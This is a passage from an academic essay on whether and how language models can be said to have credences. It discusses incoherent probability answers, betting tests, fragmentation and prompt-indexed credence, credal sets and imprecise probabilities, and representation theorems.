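The nearest coherent probabilities might not be the model's actual credences. Suppose a model has credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in three possible election winners, but its answers move towards 0.5 as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. It will answer 0.74, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 1.10. The nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance are 0.707, 0.147 and 0.147, whereas reversing the movement towards 0.5 would recover the original credences. Squared distance is a good way to estimate hidden credences if the errors in the answers are independent,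 equally large and equally likely to be positive or negative. Potash found errors that persist across wordings and vary from problem to problem, so an interpreter can't assume that these conditions hold.

Bets could help show whether a model acts on its original or its repaired probabilities. An experimenter could offer the model the rain ticket for 65p in one context window and the no-rain ticket for 45p in another. If the model acts on its original answers, it should buy both, even though they cost £1.10 together and pay only £1. If it acts on probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it should decline both. Since a risk-averse model might also decline both, the experimenter should also offer to buy the same tickets from the model at those prices, which is a good deal for the model only at the repaired probabilities.

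The experimenter would repeat this with many events and prices, and check which probabilities better predict choices not used in the repair. Finding out which repair method fits best would be much harder. At a price of 59p, a model with a credence of 0.600 in rain should buy the ticket and one with 0.583 should not, but the choice changes either model's expected profit by at most a penny. With the logit rule and $\beta$ at 0.1, the two models would buy the ticket about 52% and 48% of the time, and an experimenter would need several hundred independent choices to tell them apart.

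Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden degree of belief per case predicted many different decisions, which offers some hope that coherent credences could predict decisions. But those decisions all concerned the same proposition, so they don't show whether a model acts coherently on a statement and its negation. The studies of incoherence by Andrews and Sarkar, Potash, and Li and colleagues collected probabilities but no decisions.

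If a model's choices follow its original answers, the repaired probabilities are better advice for its users but don't describe its beliefs. They might not even be the best advice, because a user who knew that Gemini's direct answers tend to be worse than those implied by its other answers could give the direct answers less weight, instead of moving to the nearest coherent point. An interpreter would need another account of the model's beliefs. The model might have separate bodies of belief for different questions, or a set of probability functions might describe it better than a single one.

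Andrews proposes testing whether a model's choices fit coherent credences, without asking it for probabilities. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay in different circumstances, and the experimenter varies the prices. Suppose rain tickets cost twice as much as no-rain tickets, and the model still buys more rain tickets. If extra money is never worth more to it than the money it already has, its credence in rain must be at least twice its credence in no rain. If it also buys more no-rain tickets when those cost twice as much, no single pair of credences can explain both choices.

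A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which some credences and some utility function of this kind explain a finite set of such choices. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role, such as weather forecaster, throughout, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. As of August 2026, he had found no study that ran this test on a language model.

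## Credences that vary with the prompt

When a model's answers conflict, it may have several sets of credences, each of which guides its answers to some prompts and not others. Philosophers developed this idea, known as fragmentation, to describe people with inconsistent beliefs, and they call each set of beliefs a fragment.

### A street and a railroad

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gives an example of inconsistency in his own beliefs. He once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first and third beliefs put the railroad within 40 degrees of east–west, while the second puts it at least 70 degrees away.

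Lewis explains that his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments. One contained the belief about the street's direction, the other the belief about the railroad's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. He used different fragments in different situations. He believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because neither fragment contained all three. When the fragments merged, he concluded instead that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

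Robert Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that such a person can still act rationally. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, quote his view that a coherent picture of the world may guide each action even if no single picture guides them all. Andy Egan suggested in 2008 that people may need fragmentation, because their senses produce beliefs immediately but are not perfectly reliable.

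### Tables of available information

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a fragmented agent with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation with the information the agent can use in it. One example in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but confidently describes a fat, beardless man to a sketch artist. If she were merely unsure about the beard, she would hesitate in both tasks. To predict what she will do, an interpreter has to know which belief goes with which task, because another witness could hold the same two beliefs but pick beardless men and describe a bearded one.

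When beliefs come in degrees, each row contains a coherent probability function. In situation $c$, the agent should choose the act $A$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P_c(s)\,U(A,s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world and $P_c$ is the probability function in the row for $c$. An agent with only one row is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

Suppose the witness's credence that the man had a beard is 0.9 at the lineup and 0.2 with the artist. At the lineup she would pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if he had a beard. With the artist she would pay 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if he didn't. Together the tickets cost her £1.70 and pay £1 whether or not he had a beard, even though her credences in "beard" and "no beard" add up to 1 in each situation. Someone who fitted a single credence to both situations by least squares would get 0.55, and would wrongly predict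 that she hesitates in both.

It might seem simpler to give such a person a single set of incoherent credences. Elga and Rayo object that even people who make logical mistakes should respect obvious implications. For instance, nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If $A_1$ obviously implies $A_2$, which obviously implies $A_3$, and so on, then an agent with credences $q$ that respects every step must have

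$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n).$$

If a single set of credences respects each obvious step in a chain from $A_1$ to $A_n$, it also respects the implication from $A_1$ to $A_n$, however hard that is to see. So a theory that gives people only one set of credences can't require them to respect every obvious implication without also requiring them to respect difficult ones. Fragmentation avoids this problem by giving people several sets, since different steps may come to mind in different situations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than a theory on which people give credence to impossible situations, but he still calls it a "crude simplification".

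Elga and Rayo also allow each row to have its own utilities. If a model orders a medical test after one prompt and declines it after another, either its credence in the disease or the weight it gives to a missed case may have changed. An interpreter looking for fragments of belief therefore has to keep the stakes fixed.

### Prompt-indexed credence

A prompt-indexed credence, $P_c(A)$, is a language model's degree of belief in $A$ when it responds to prompts of type $c$. An interpreter who attributes such credences predicts two things. First, the model's answers within one type of prompt should be coherent, so that $P_c(A)$ and $P_c(\neg A)$ add up to 1. Second, the difference in credence between prompts of types $c$ and $d$, $P_c(A) - P_d(A)$, should recur when the experimenter repeats the questions, rewords them or asks for decisions instead of probabilities.

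In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test the first prediction for the narrowest type of context, a single dialogue. They wrote 30 sets of related questions based on a collection of forecasting questions. Ten sets paired an event with its negation, ten listed six increasingly demanding versions of an event, and ten gave two wordings of the same question. Three models answered the questions in separate conversations and then in one dialogue.

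In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 35% that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and 88% that it would not. It also gave 60% that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas, but 80% that it would control at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and rule of probability, more than half the sets contained a violation. Within a single dialogue, violations fell sharply for all three models, to 10% of the sets for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

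The result is weaker evidence of coherent fragments than it seems, because Gemini's earlier answers were in its context. After giving 0.35 for a blockade, it could get a coherent answer for "no blockade" by subtracting 0.35 from 1. An experimenter could check for this by reversing the order of the questions. If Gemini then gave 0.88 for "no blockade" and 0.12 for a blockade, both dialogues would be coherent, but its credence in a blockade would depend on which question came first.

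Sampling could also explain some of the violations in separate conversations, since Filbry and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and counted any deviation, however small. Suppose a model answers 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40 equally often for an event, and 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70 equally often for its negation. Its average answers are coherent, but six of the nine possible pairs don't add up to 1. Some of the rewordings also change the question. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5 32B may have been coherent when it gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down. This difference doesn't explain Gemini's answers, which were 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down.

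### Reasoning that the model has already written

A model's context also includes any reasoning it has already written. As mentioned earlier, Smolin and Wilder branched each piece of reasoning into several continuations, and found that the reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a case. They asked the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, for a number only after the reasoning. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between the average answers for different pieces of reasoning, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of answers that follow the same piece, the share of the variation due to the reasoning is

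$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The share is one half if, for example, both standard deviations are 10 percentage points.

A second experiment tested whether these differences carried over to decisions. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and continued each one separately with each of their 16 prompts. They used the model's judgments of likelihood to predict its decisions, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the judgment and the decision followed the same piece of reasoning. But answers that followed other reasoning about the same case usually still had some predictive value.

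Reasoning gives the model no new facts about the patient, so an ideal Bayesian's credence wouldn't change. But reasoning may give the model access to facts it already had. Elga and Rayo compare two people who both know the word "dreamt", but only one can think of an English word ending in "mt". When the other sees the answer, he gains access to something he already knew. Similarly, a model that happens to write about a patient's age may then use what it learned in training about age and kidney disease.

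It is better to treat pieces of reasoning as a source of random variation than to treat each one as a separate fragment of the model, because an experimenter can't list the pieces in advance.

### A secret that changes during the conversation

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model's hidden state stays the same within one conversation. They told a model to choose one of ten numbers or ten named things and keep it secret. Another model tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions, as in Twenty Questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate context and asked which item the first model had chosen.

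| Model, without extended reasoning | Turns on which the chosen number changed | Turns on which the chosen thing changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

The choice changed at least once in nearly every conversation. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because these models ran at temperature 0. A third model checked GPT-4o's answers to the other model and found no contradictions among them, so consistent answers are not good evidence of a constant hidden choice.

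The likely explanation is that the model never stored a choice. The conversation didn't contain one either, so each copy had to produce an item that fitted the answers so far. Luo and colleagues found that the choice kept shifting unless the context stated it.

Training could improve one kind of consistency without the other. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their initial values. The number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the model still contradicted itself in every conversation. A more standard training objective reduced contradictions to 14% of conversations, but the number still changed on 32% of turns.

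A model's credences may be more stable than arbitrary choices such as its secret number. A forecast about Taiwan, for example, can draw on facts the model learned in training, which stay the same from turn to turn. But if credences changed with every turn, as these choices did, an access table would need a new row for each turn.

### Noise, evidence and fragments

Suppose a model gives a drug a 20% chance of causing headaches after one prompt and a 60% chance after another. The difference could be due to sampling, to evidence in only one of the prompts, or to separate fragments. The table shows how an experimenter could distinguish these explanations.

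| Explanation | If the experimenter repeats both prompts many times | If the experimenter also puts the same evidence in both |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The averages become nearly equal | They remain nearly equal |
| Updating on evidence | The difference remains | The difference disappears |
| Fragments | The difference remains | The difference remains, and answers of each type are coherent |

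If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, 50 independent runs of each prompt would give a standard error of 0.02 for the difference between the averages. A real difference of 0.4, or even 0.1, would be easy to detect.

The experimenter can also confirm that a model is updating by checking the size of the change. If a prompt adds evidence $E$, the new credence in $A$ should equal the old credence in $A$ given $E$. Filbry and colleagues made a related check with a game in which the model guesses an animal. They compared the model's probabilities for the candidate animals with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to its own judgments about each separate question and answer. The two soon diverged without extended reasoning, but with it Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

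They also invented proteins with known statistical properties so they could calculate the correct answer. In one case, an experiment should have raised the probability of one protein to 0.967. Gemma answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. A model could therefore give different answers to two prompts because it reasons after only one of them and updates badly without reasoning. An experimenter should allow the same amount of reasoning after both prompts.

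A lasting difference between prompts establishes a fragment only if the answers to each type of prompt are coherent with one another. For example, Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks, such as one about a phone battery, to requests for stock forecasts. If the battery remark had brought a different fragment into use, the model's answers to all the questions with that remark should have been coherent with one another. Instead they became less coherent, so the remark seems to have distorted the answers.

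Fragments in a model could also last longer than Lewis's did. When he put his together, he changed his beliefs permanently. A model shown its conflicting answers may reconcile them in that conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the conflict can return in the next one.

### One credence for every prompt

Critics of fragmentation object that an access table with very narrow situations becomes a list of everything the agent does. An interpreter could give a model a credence of 0.35 in a blockade when the question is worded one way, 0.12 when it is worded another way, and so on for every prompt. Such a table could fit any set of answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo accept that this is a real danger, and reply that the situations should be narrow enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behavior as possible, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description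 of it.

This reply becomes testable if the interpreter names a few fragments in advance and uses them to predict new answers. Suppose an experimenter suspects that a model has one credence about the drug when a prompt uses clinical language and another when it uses everyday language, even though the evidence is the same. The experimenter writes 20 prompts of each kind and estimates the credences from half of them, getting 0.2 for clinical prompts and 0.6 for everyday ones. The other prompts offer tickets that pay £1 if the drug causes headaches.

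| Account | Ticket costs 30p | Ticket costs 50p |
|---|---|---|
| Two fragments, with credences of 0.2 and 0.6 | Buys only after everyday prompts | Buys only after everyday prompts |
| One credence of 0.4 | Buys after both | Buys after neither |
| A separate credence for every prompt | No prediction | No prediction |

This test is informative because the account with two fragments could fail it. The model might buy or decline regardless of the language, or its choices might vary from prompt to prompt in a way that neither kind of language explains. The experimenter should also check that dividing the prompts at random into two groups doesn't predict the new choices just as well.

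Some evidence suggests that models, at least strong ones, have few fragments. In Smolin and Wilder's main experiment, a single hidden number for each case predicted answers to 16 different prompts, and adding a second number barely improved the predictions. Reports, bets and medical decisions therefore don't seem to draw on separate fragments in those models. But the prompts differed mainly in the type of answer required, so a change of role, language or subject might still bring a different fragment into use.

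### Weights, instances and personas

If a model's credences differ between prompts, whether its beliefs conflict depends on what has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder describe three candidates: the model's weights, an instance (the weights together with a particular text), and the model in a particular persona. Their sources for this distinction include David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) and *Where is the mind?* (2026) by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin.

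If the weights hold the credences, then Gemini's 35% and 88% belong to one believer, whose beliefs are either fragmented or incoherent. If each instance is a separate believer, the two answers are more like a disagreement between two people, which the rules of probability don't require to add up to 1, so the relevant test would be the one within a single dialogue. If a persona holds the credences, they should stay the same in every conversation where the model plays that character, and may change when it plays another.

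The branching experiment supports a mixture of the first two views. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped predict one another, as they should if the weights give all instances similar beliefs. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better, which suggests beliefs also differ between instances. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled the question, and they didn't vary the persona. To test the third view, an experimenter could have a model play several characters with the same evidence and check whether each character's credences recur in new conversations.

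The twenty-questions study raises a difficulty for the second view. If an instance is the weights plus a particular text, each new turn creates a new instance, so a credence would belong to a believer that exists only until the next message. An interpreter could instead treat the whole conversation as one believer whose credences change as the text grows. But that believer would sometimes change its mind for no reason, since GPT-4o's secret number changed without any evidence that it had chosen a different one.

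## Imprecise credences from few or incomplete choices

Even if a model has one stable credence for each type of prompt, an interpreter sees only some of its choices, and these usually fit a range of credences. Observing more choices might narrow the range, or the model may have no exact credence.

### Limits from a few bets

Suppose a shipment can arrive early, on time or late, and a model decides whether to take each of five bets on when it will arrive, with stakes in points. If every point is worth the same to the model, each bet it takes puts a lower limit on its credence that the bet will win, and each bet it refuses puts an upper limit on that credence.

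| Bet | Choice | Limit on the credence |
|---|---|---|
| Early: win 4 or lose 1 | Takes it | At least 0.20 |
| Early: win 2 or lose 1 | Refuses | At most 0.333 |
| On time: win 1 or lose 1 | Takes it | At least 0.50 |
| On time: win 2 or lose 3 | Refuses | At most 0.60 |
| Early or on time: win 1 or lose 3 | Refuses | At most 0.75 |

The first two bets alone put the credence in an early arrival between 0.20 and 0.333. But the shipment can't be both early and on time, so coherent credences in the two must add up to no more than 0.75. The credence in "on time" is at least 0.50, which leaves at most 0.25 for "early". The credence in "early" is at least 0.20, which leaves at most 0.55 for "on time".

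These limits depend on the model's utilities. If losses count double, the two bets on an early arrival put the credence in it between 0.333 and 0.50 instead. The other bets can test this possibility. The third bet would then put the credence in "on time" at 0.667 or more, so the two credences would add up to at least 1, but refusing the last bet would put their sum at no more than 0.857. No coherent credences meet both conditions. The five choices fit coherent credences only if a loss counts at most about 1.23 times as much as an equal win.

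### Limits for many utility functions at once

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, proved the theorem behind the earlier test in which a model divides a budget between rain and no-rain tickets. The theorem doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function, but it assumes that extra money is never worth more than the money the agent already has, and that money is worth the same whatever happens. If the function is smooth and the agent buys some of each ticket, the best division satisfies

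$$P(s)\,u'(x_s) = \lambda\,p_s$$

for every circumstance $s$. Here $x_s$ is the payoff if $s$ happens, $u'(x_s)$ is the value of a little more money at that point, $p_s$ is the price of a ticket that pays £1, and $\lambda$ is the same for every ticket in one budget. Dividing the equation for rain by the one for no rain gives

$$\frac{P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{no rain})} = \frac{p_{\text{rain}}}{p_{\text{no rain}}} \times \frac{u'(x_{\text{no rain}})}{u'(x_{\text{rain}})}.$$

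If the agent buys more rain tickets than no-rain tickets, the last fraction is at least 1, so its odds of rain are at least the ratio of the rain price to the no-rain price. Suppose a model buys more rain tickets when they cost 40p and no-rain tickets cost 60p, but more no-rain tickets when rain tickets cost 55p and no-rain tickets cost 45p. Its credence in rain is then between 0.40 and 0.55, however much it dislikes risk.

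For larger sets of choices, Echenique and Saito compare payoffs in combinations where the unknown credences and values of $\lambda$ cancel out, leaving a condition on the prices that a computer can check efficiently by linear programming. They also give a weaker condition for agents that value money differently in different circumstances, like the man whose wife is having an operation. As in his case, choices that meet only the weaker condition put no limits on the agent's credences.

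Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, also allow for agents that enjoy risk. In one example, an agent chooses payoffs of (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets, where each pair gives the payoffs in two circumstances with known chances. Each budget contains infinitely many options, but they prove that it is enough to check the options whose payoffs are each either zero or an amount that appears in the agent's choices. In the example, this means finding utilities for the seven amounts from 0 to 6. The problem is harder if the chances are unknown, because unknown credences then multiply unknown utilities. Echenique and Saito note that no efficient method is known for solving systems with such products in general.

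People rarely pass these tests exactly. Hardly anyone passed when Polisson and colleagues applied theirs to an experiment in which each person made 50 choices. When the test allowed people to waste up to 10% of their budget, over 80% of them made choices that fit some utility function, and expected utility explained the choices of more than half of that group. For language models, Andrews proposes ignoring small differences between payoffs. Suppose a model buys 10 rain tickets and 9 no-rain tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much, and 5 rain tickets and 10 no-rain tickets when no-rain tickets cost twice as much. No single credence explains both choices, but they pass if the test treats 9 and 10 as equal.

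### Credal sets

When choices don't determine a system's exact credences, an interpreter can represent them with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions, instead of a single function. For the shipment, this set contains every coherent assignment of credences that meets the five limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact credences.

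The set contains more information than the separate ranges. A committee member can give "early" 0.25 or "on time" 0.55, but not both, because they add up to 0.80. A ticket worth 2 points if the shipment is early and 1 if it is on time therefore has an expected value between 0.9 and 1.0, whereas combining the two upper limits would give 1.05. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming can find the lowest expected value of any bet. The lowest expected values of all possible bets determine the set if it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

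The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the ends of such a range as prices. The lower probability $\underline{P}(A)$ is the highest price an agent would pay for a ticket that pays £1 if $A$ is true, and the upper probability $\overline{P}(A)$ is the lowest price at which it would sell one. They are related by

$$\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\neg A).$$

An agent with a lower probability of 0.20 and an upper probability of 0.25 would neither buy nor sell at 22p. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) explains that such prices are incoherent if prices for some events imply incompatible prices for others. An agent that would pay 50p for an "on time" ticket and 25p for a "late" ticket has in effect offered 75p for a "not early" ticket, so its upper probability for "early" can't be above 0.25.

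Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane drop the completeness condition, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, but keep other conditions such as transitivity. They prove that at least one pair of a probability function and a utility function still agrees with all the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, every such pair gives $X$ the higher expected utility. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls this one-way agreement, because every such pair might favor $X$ even when the agent has no preference between $X$ and $Y$. The paper strengthens one condition to obtain agreement in both directions.

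The set contains pairs because a credence fits the choices only in combination with certain utilities, as in Jeffrey's theory. The choices about the two bets on an early arrival fit a credence of 0.25 if losses and wins count equally, but if losses count double, they fit 0.40 and not 0.25. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) points out that the sets in this theorem need not include their boundaries. For example, if a model strictly prefers taking the first bet to refusing it, its credence can be as close to 0.20 as you like but not equal to it.

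### Should credences be sharp?

A credal set may describe only what an interpreter doesn't know. Joyce, Walley and Isaac Levi go further and hold that a rational agent may have no exact credence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes their view attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why your credence that the next object will be toothpaste should be 54%, or any other particular number. Joyce argues that more computing power or self-knowledge wouldn't help, because the evidence itself is unspecific. He thinks the right response is to keep every credence function the evidence doesn't exclude.

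Elga rejects this view because he thinks it gives no acceptable guidance for action. Suppose an agent cares only about money and knows that it will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga thinks a rational agent can't refuse both. An agent with an exact credence always accepts at least one, because the first bet is good if its credence in rain is below 0.6 and the second is good if it is above 0.4. But if an agent's credence in rain ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, its committee disagrees about both bets. According to Elga, Levi's and Walley's rules allow it to refuse both.

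He considers several ways to forbid this:

- The agent could bet as if its credence were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. But it would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and an exact value seems no easier to justify than an exact credence.
- Refusing the bet against rain could narrow the agent's range to between 0.60 and 0.80. But then putting on a rain poncho could make someone more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather.
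- Refusing the bet against rain could commit the agent to taking the bet on rain. But when the second bet arrives, it has the same possible payoffs as it would if the first had never been offered. Elga doesn't see why an agent that cares only about money should treat it differently.

Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that choices made over time are evidence for imprecise credences. One can also accept that refusing both bets is a mistake without attributing it to imprecise credences. Every member of the committee prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so an agent that chose a whole plan in advance could avoid the loss. Elga's last objection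 applies only if the agent can reconsider the plan when offered the second bet.

Joyce also holds that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that this is incompatible with his defense of imprecise credences. They rely on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. So an experimenter can't use a rule like squared error to get a model to report a range honestly.

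The principle of charity favors attributing rational attitudes, so if Elga is right, it counts against attributing imprecise credences. But a language model needn't be perfectly rational, so it could still have them. An agent that always followed the midpoint rule would make the same bets as an agent with a credence of exactly 0.45, so an interpretationist would have no reason based on its bets to say that its credence was really a range.

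### Too little data, no sharp credence, or noise

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers a model a choice between a cash sum and a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and lets the model answer that it has no preference. The results can show why the model's credence seems unsettled.

| Explanation | When the experimenter tries more cash sums | When the experimenter improves one option in an unsettled choice |
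|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The range of possible credences keeps shrinking | The model chooses the improved option |
| No sharp credence | The range stops shrinking | The choice can remain unsettled |
| Noise | The model takes the ticket gradually less often as the cash sum rises | The model takes the improved option somewhat more often |

The last column describes the small-improvement test. If a model is indifferent between the ticket and 45p, adding a penny to the ticket should make it choose the ticket. If its credence ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, the extra penny changes little, because some committee members still value the ticket at much less than 45p. The experimenter should also check that the model prefers the ticket with the penny to the ticket alone. If it doesn't, it may have ignored the penny.

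A penny is too small an improvement for testing a noisy agent. Under the logit rule, a model with a credence of 0.45 and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would choose the ticket over 45p half the time. Adding a penny would raise this only to 55%, while adding 10p would raise it to 88%, which is much easier to detect. But 10p might not settle the choice for a model whose credence ranges from 0.10 to 0.80.

This test won't identify agents that have imprecise credences but can still compare any two options. For example, an agent that follows the maxmin rule chooses the option with the highest expected utility in the worst case allowed by its credal set. If two options are tied, adding a penny to one makes the agent prefer it. Daniel Ellsberg's bets can identify such an agent. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue,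 but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had exact credences, the first preference would mean that they thought red more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. The maxmin rule explains both preferences, because the worst-case chances are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

The prize is the same in every bet, so attitudes to risk can't explain the pattern. Too little data can't explain it either, because then at least one exact credence function would fit the choices. But the pattern may arise because some people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the unknown proportions. A language model's training data probably includes Ellsberg's urn, so an experimenter should use an unfamiliar version. The experimenter should also repeat it to rule out noise.

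Imprecise credences may also explain less than these examples suggest. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested students and a broad sample of Americans on choices between investments. Most maximized some utility function, but they responded to prices too weakly to fit expected utility, and the maxmin rule did not explain their choices any better.

Elga's bets are a poor test of imprecise credences by themselves. An agent that has a credence of exactly 0.5 and counts losses double would value each bet at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5, so it would refuse both if it considered them separately.

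### What forced choices hide

A model that has to answer "A" or "B", as in Mazeika and colleagues' questions, can't show that it has no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that revealed preference theory has the same limitation, because it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

Clear and consistent answers don't prove that a preference exists either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models recognize gaps in other people's preferences. In one version, a prompt ranked foods in the order a person liked them, then asked which of two pairs of foods the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, the two models tested almost never said so, although they correctly answered every matching question where it did. They tended to answer using a fixed rule instead. A model that used such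 a rule where its own preferences had gaps could pass tests of transitivity without having a preference between many of the options.

Some measures of completeness don't address this problem. Buchanan and Foster measure the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that picked "A" or "B" at random every time would get a perfect score. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts an answer of "incomparable", which may express a missing preference, as a violation of completeness. It also counts answers that change when the options switch places, but those may only reflect a bias towards one position.

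*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to express a preference. It asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The paper then ranked the values by the remaining answers and compared this ranking with one based on the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

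Letting models give neutral answers about the values, but not in the dilemmas, generally made the two rankings more alike. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models therefore seem to have given neutral answers where a forced answer would have been a poor guide to what they would do. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

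These neutral answers don't show how many preferences were missing. "Equal Preference" describes indifference, and "Depends" is a sensible answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, even for someone with a firm preference in every actual case. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely changed the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and that the definite answers they still gave closely resembled those they gave when forced to choose.

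Refusals are ambiguous too, since developers train models to avoid some comparisons. An experimenter can check for this by making one option much better. A model whose credence in rain ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 should choose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains over 5p, and choose 90p over the ticket. If it refuses both times, it is probably avoiding the comparison.

The prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar 2026) come close to a small-improvement test, because they compare different levels of one outcome with a fixed alternative. But the model must choose "A" or "B". No published study appears to have combined small improvements with the option to express no preference. Doing so would show whether a model's neutral answers reflect indifference or a missing preference.

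## Whether a good fit to choices shows that a system has credences

Suppose an interpreter settles on one credence function $p$ and one set of utilities for a model, and these go on to predict its new choices accurately. To conclude that the model really has those credences, the interpreter needs an argument like this one:

1. The model's choices fit the maximization of expected utility with the credence function $p$.
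2. Whatever fits a system's choices best is what the system believes.
3. Therefore $p$ is the model's credence function.

A good fit to a system's choices doesn't show that the system has credences if a different function fits those choices equally well, or if a system can fit a description without having the beliefs the description mentions.

### A rival that fits equally well

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that if an agent's preferences meet a representation theorem's conditions, they also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. His example replaces each credence $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$. Ramsey's traveller, with credences of 0.7 that the road is right and 0.3 that it is wrong, then has degrees of belief of 7.3 and 3.7. These add up to 11, although certainty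 is 10 on this scale.

The traveller was indifferent between taking the road, worth 10 if right and 0 if wrong, and asking the way, worth 7 in either case. Weighting these utilities by $b$ gives 73 for taking the road and 77 for asking, which wrongly predicts that the traveller will prefer to ask. But if the traveller subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before weighting, both options come to 63. With this change to the decision rule, $b$ predicts the same choices as $p$.

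| | With $p$ | With $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 1 | 10 |
| Impossibility | 0 | 1 |
| "$A$ or $B$", if they are incompatible | $p(A) + p(B)$ | $b(A) + b(B) - 1$ |
| Quantity the agent maximizes | $\sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$ | $\sum_s (b(s) - 1)\,U(s)$ |
| Degree of belief in $A$ after learning $E$ | $\dfrac{p(A \land E)}{p(E)}$ | $1 + 9\,\dfrac{b(A \land E) - 1}{b(E) - 1}$ |

One reply is that $p$ is simpler, because $b$ needs a correction in every rule. That is a good reason to use $p$ in calculations but a weak reason to think $b$ is false, since an engineer could build a machine that stored 7.3 and subtracted 1 before multiplying.

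Another reply is that credences explain more than choices. How confident people are also affects how surprised they will be, what they fear and how they respond to evidence. This reply helps against some rivals, but not against $b$, because any law that connects $p$ with surprise or fear still holds if we replace $p$ with $(b-1)/9$.

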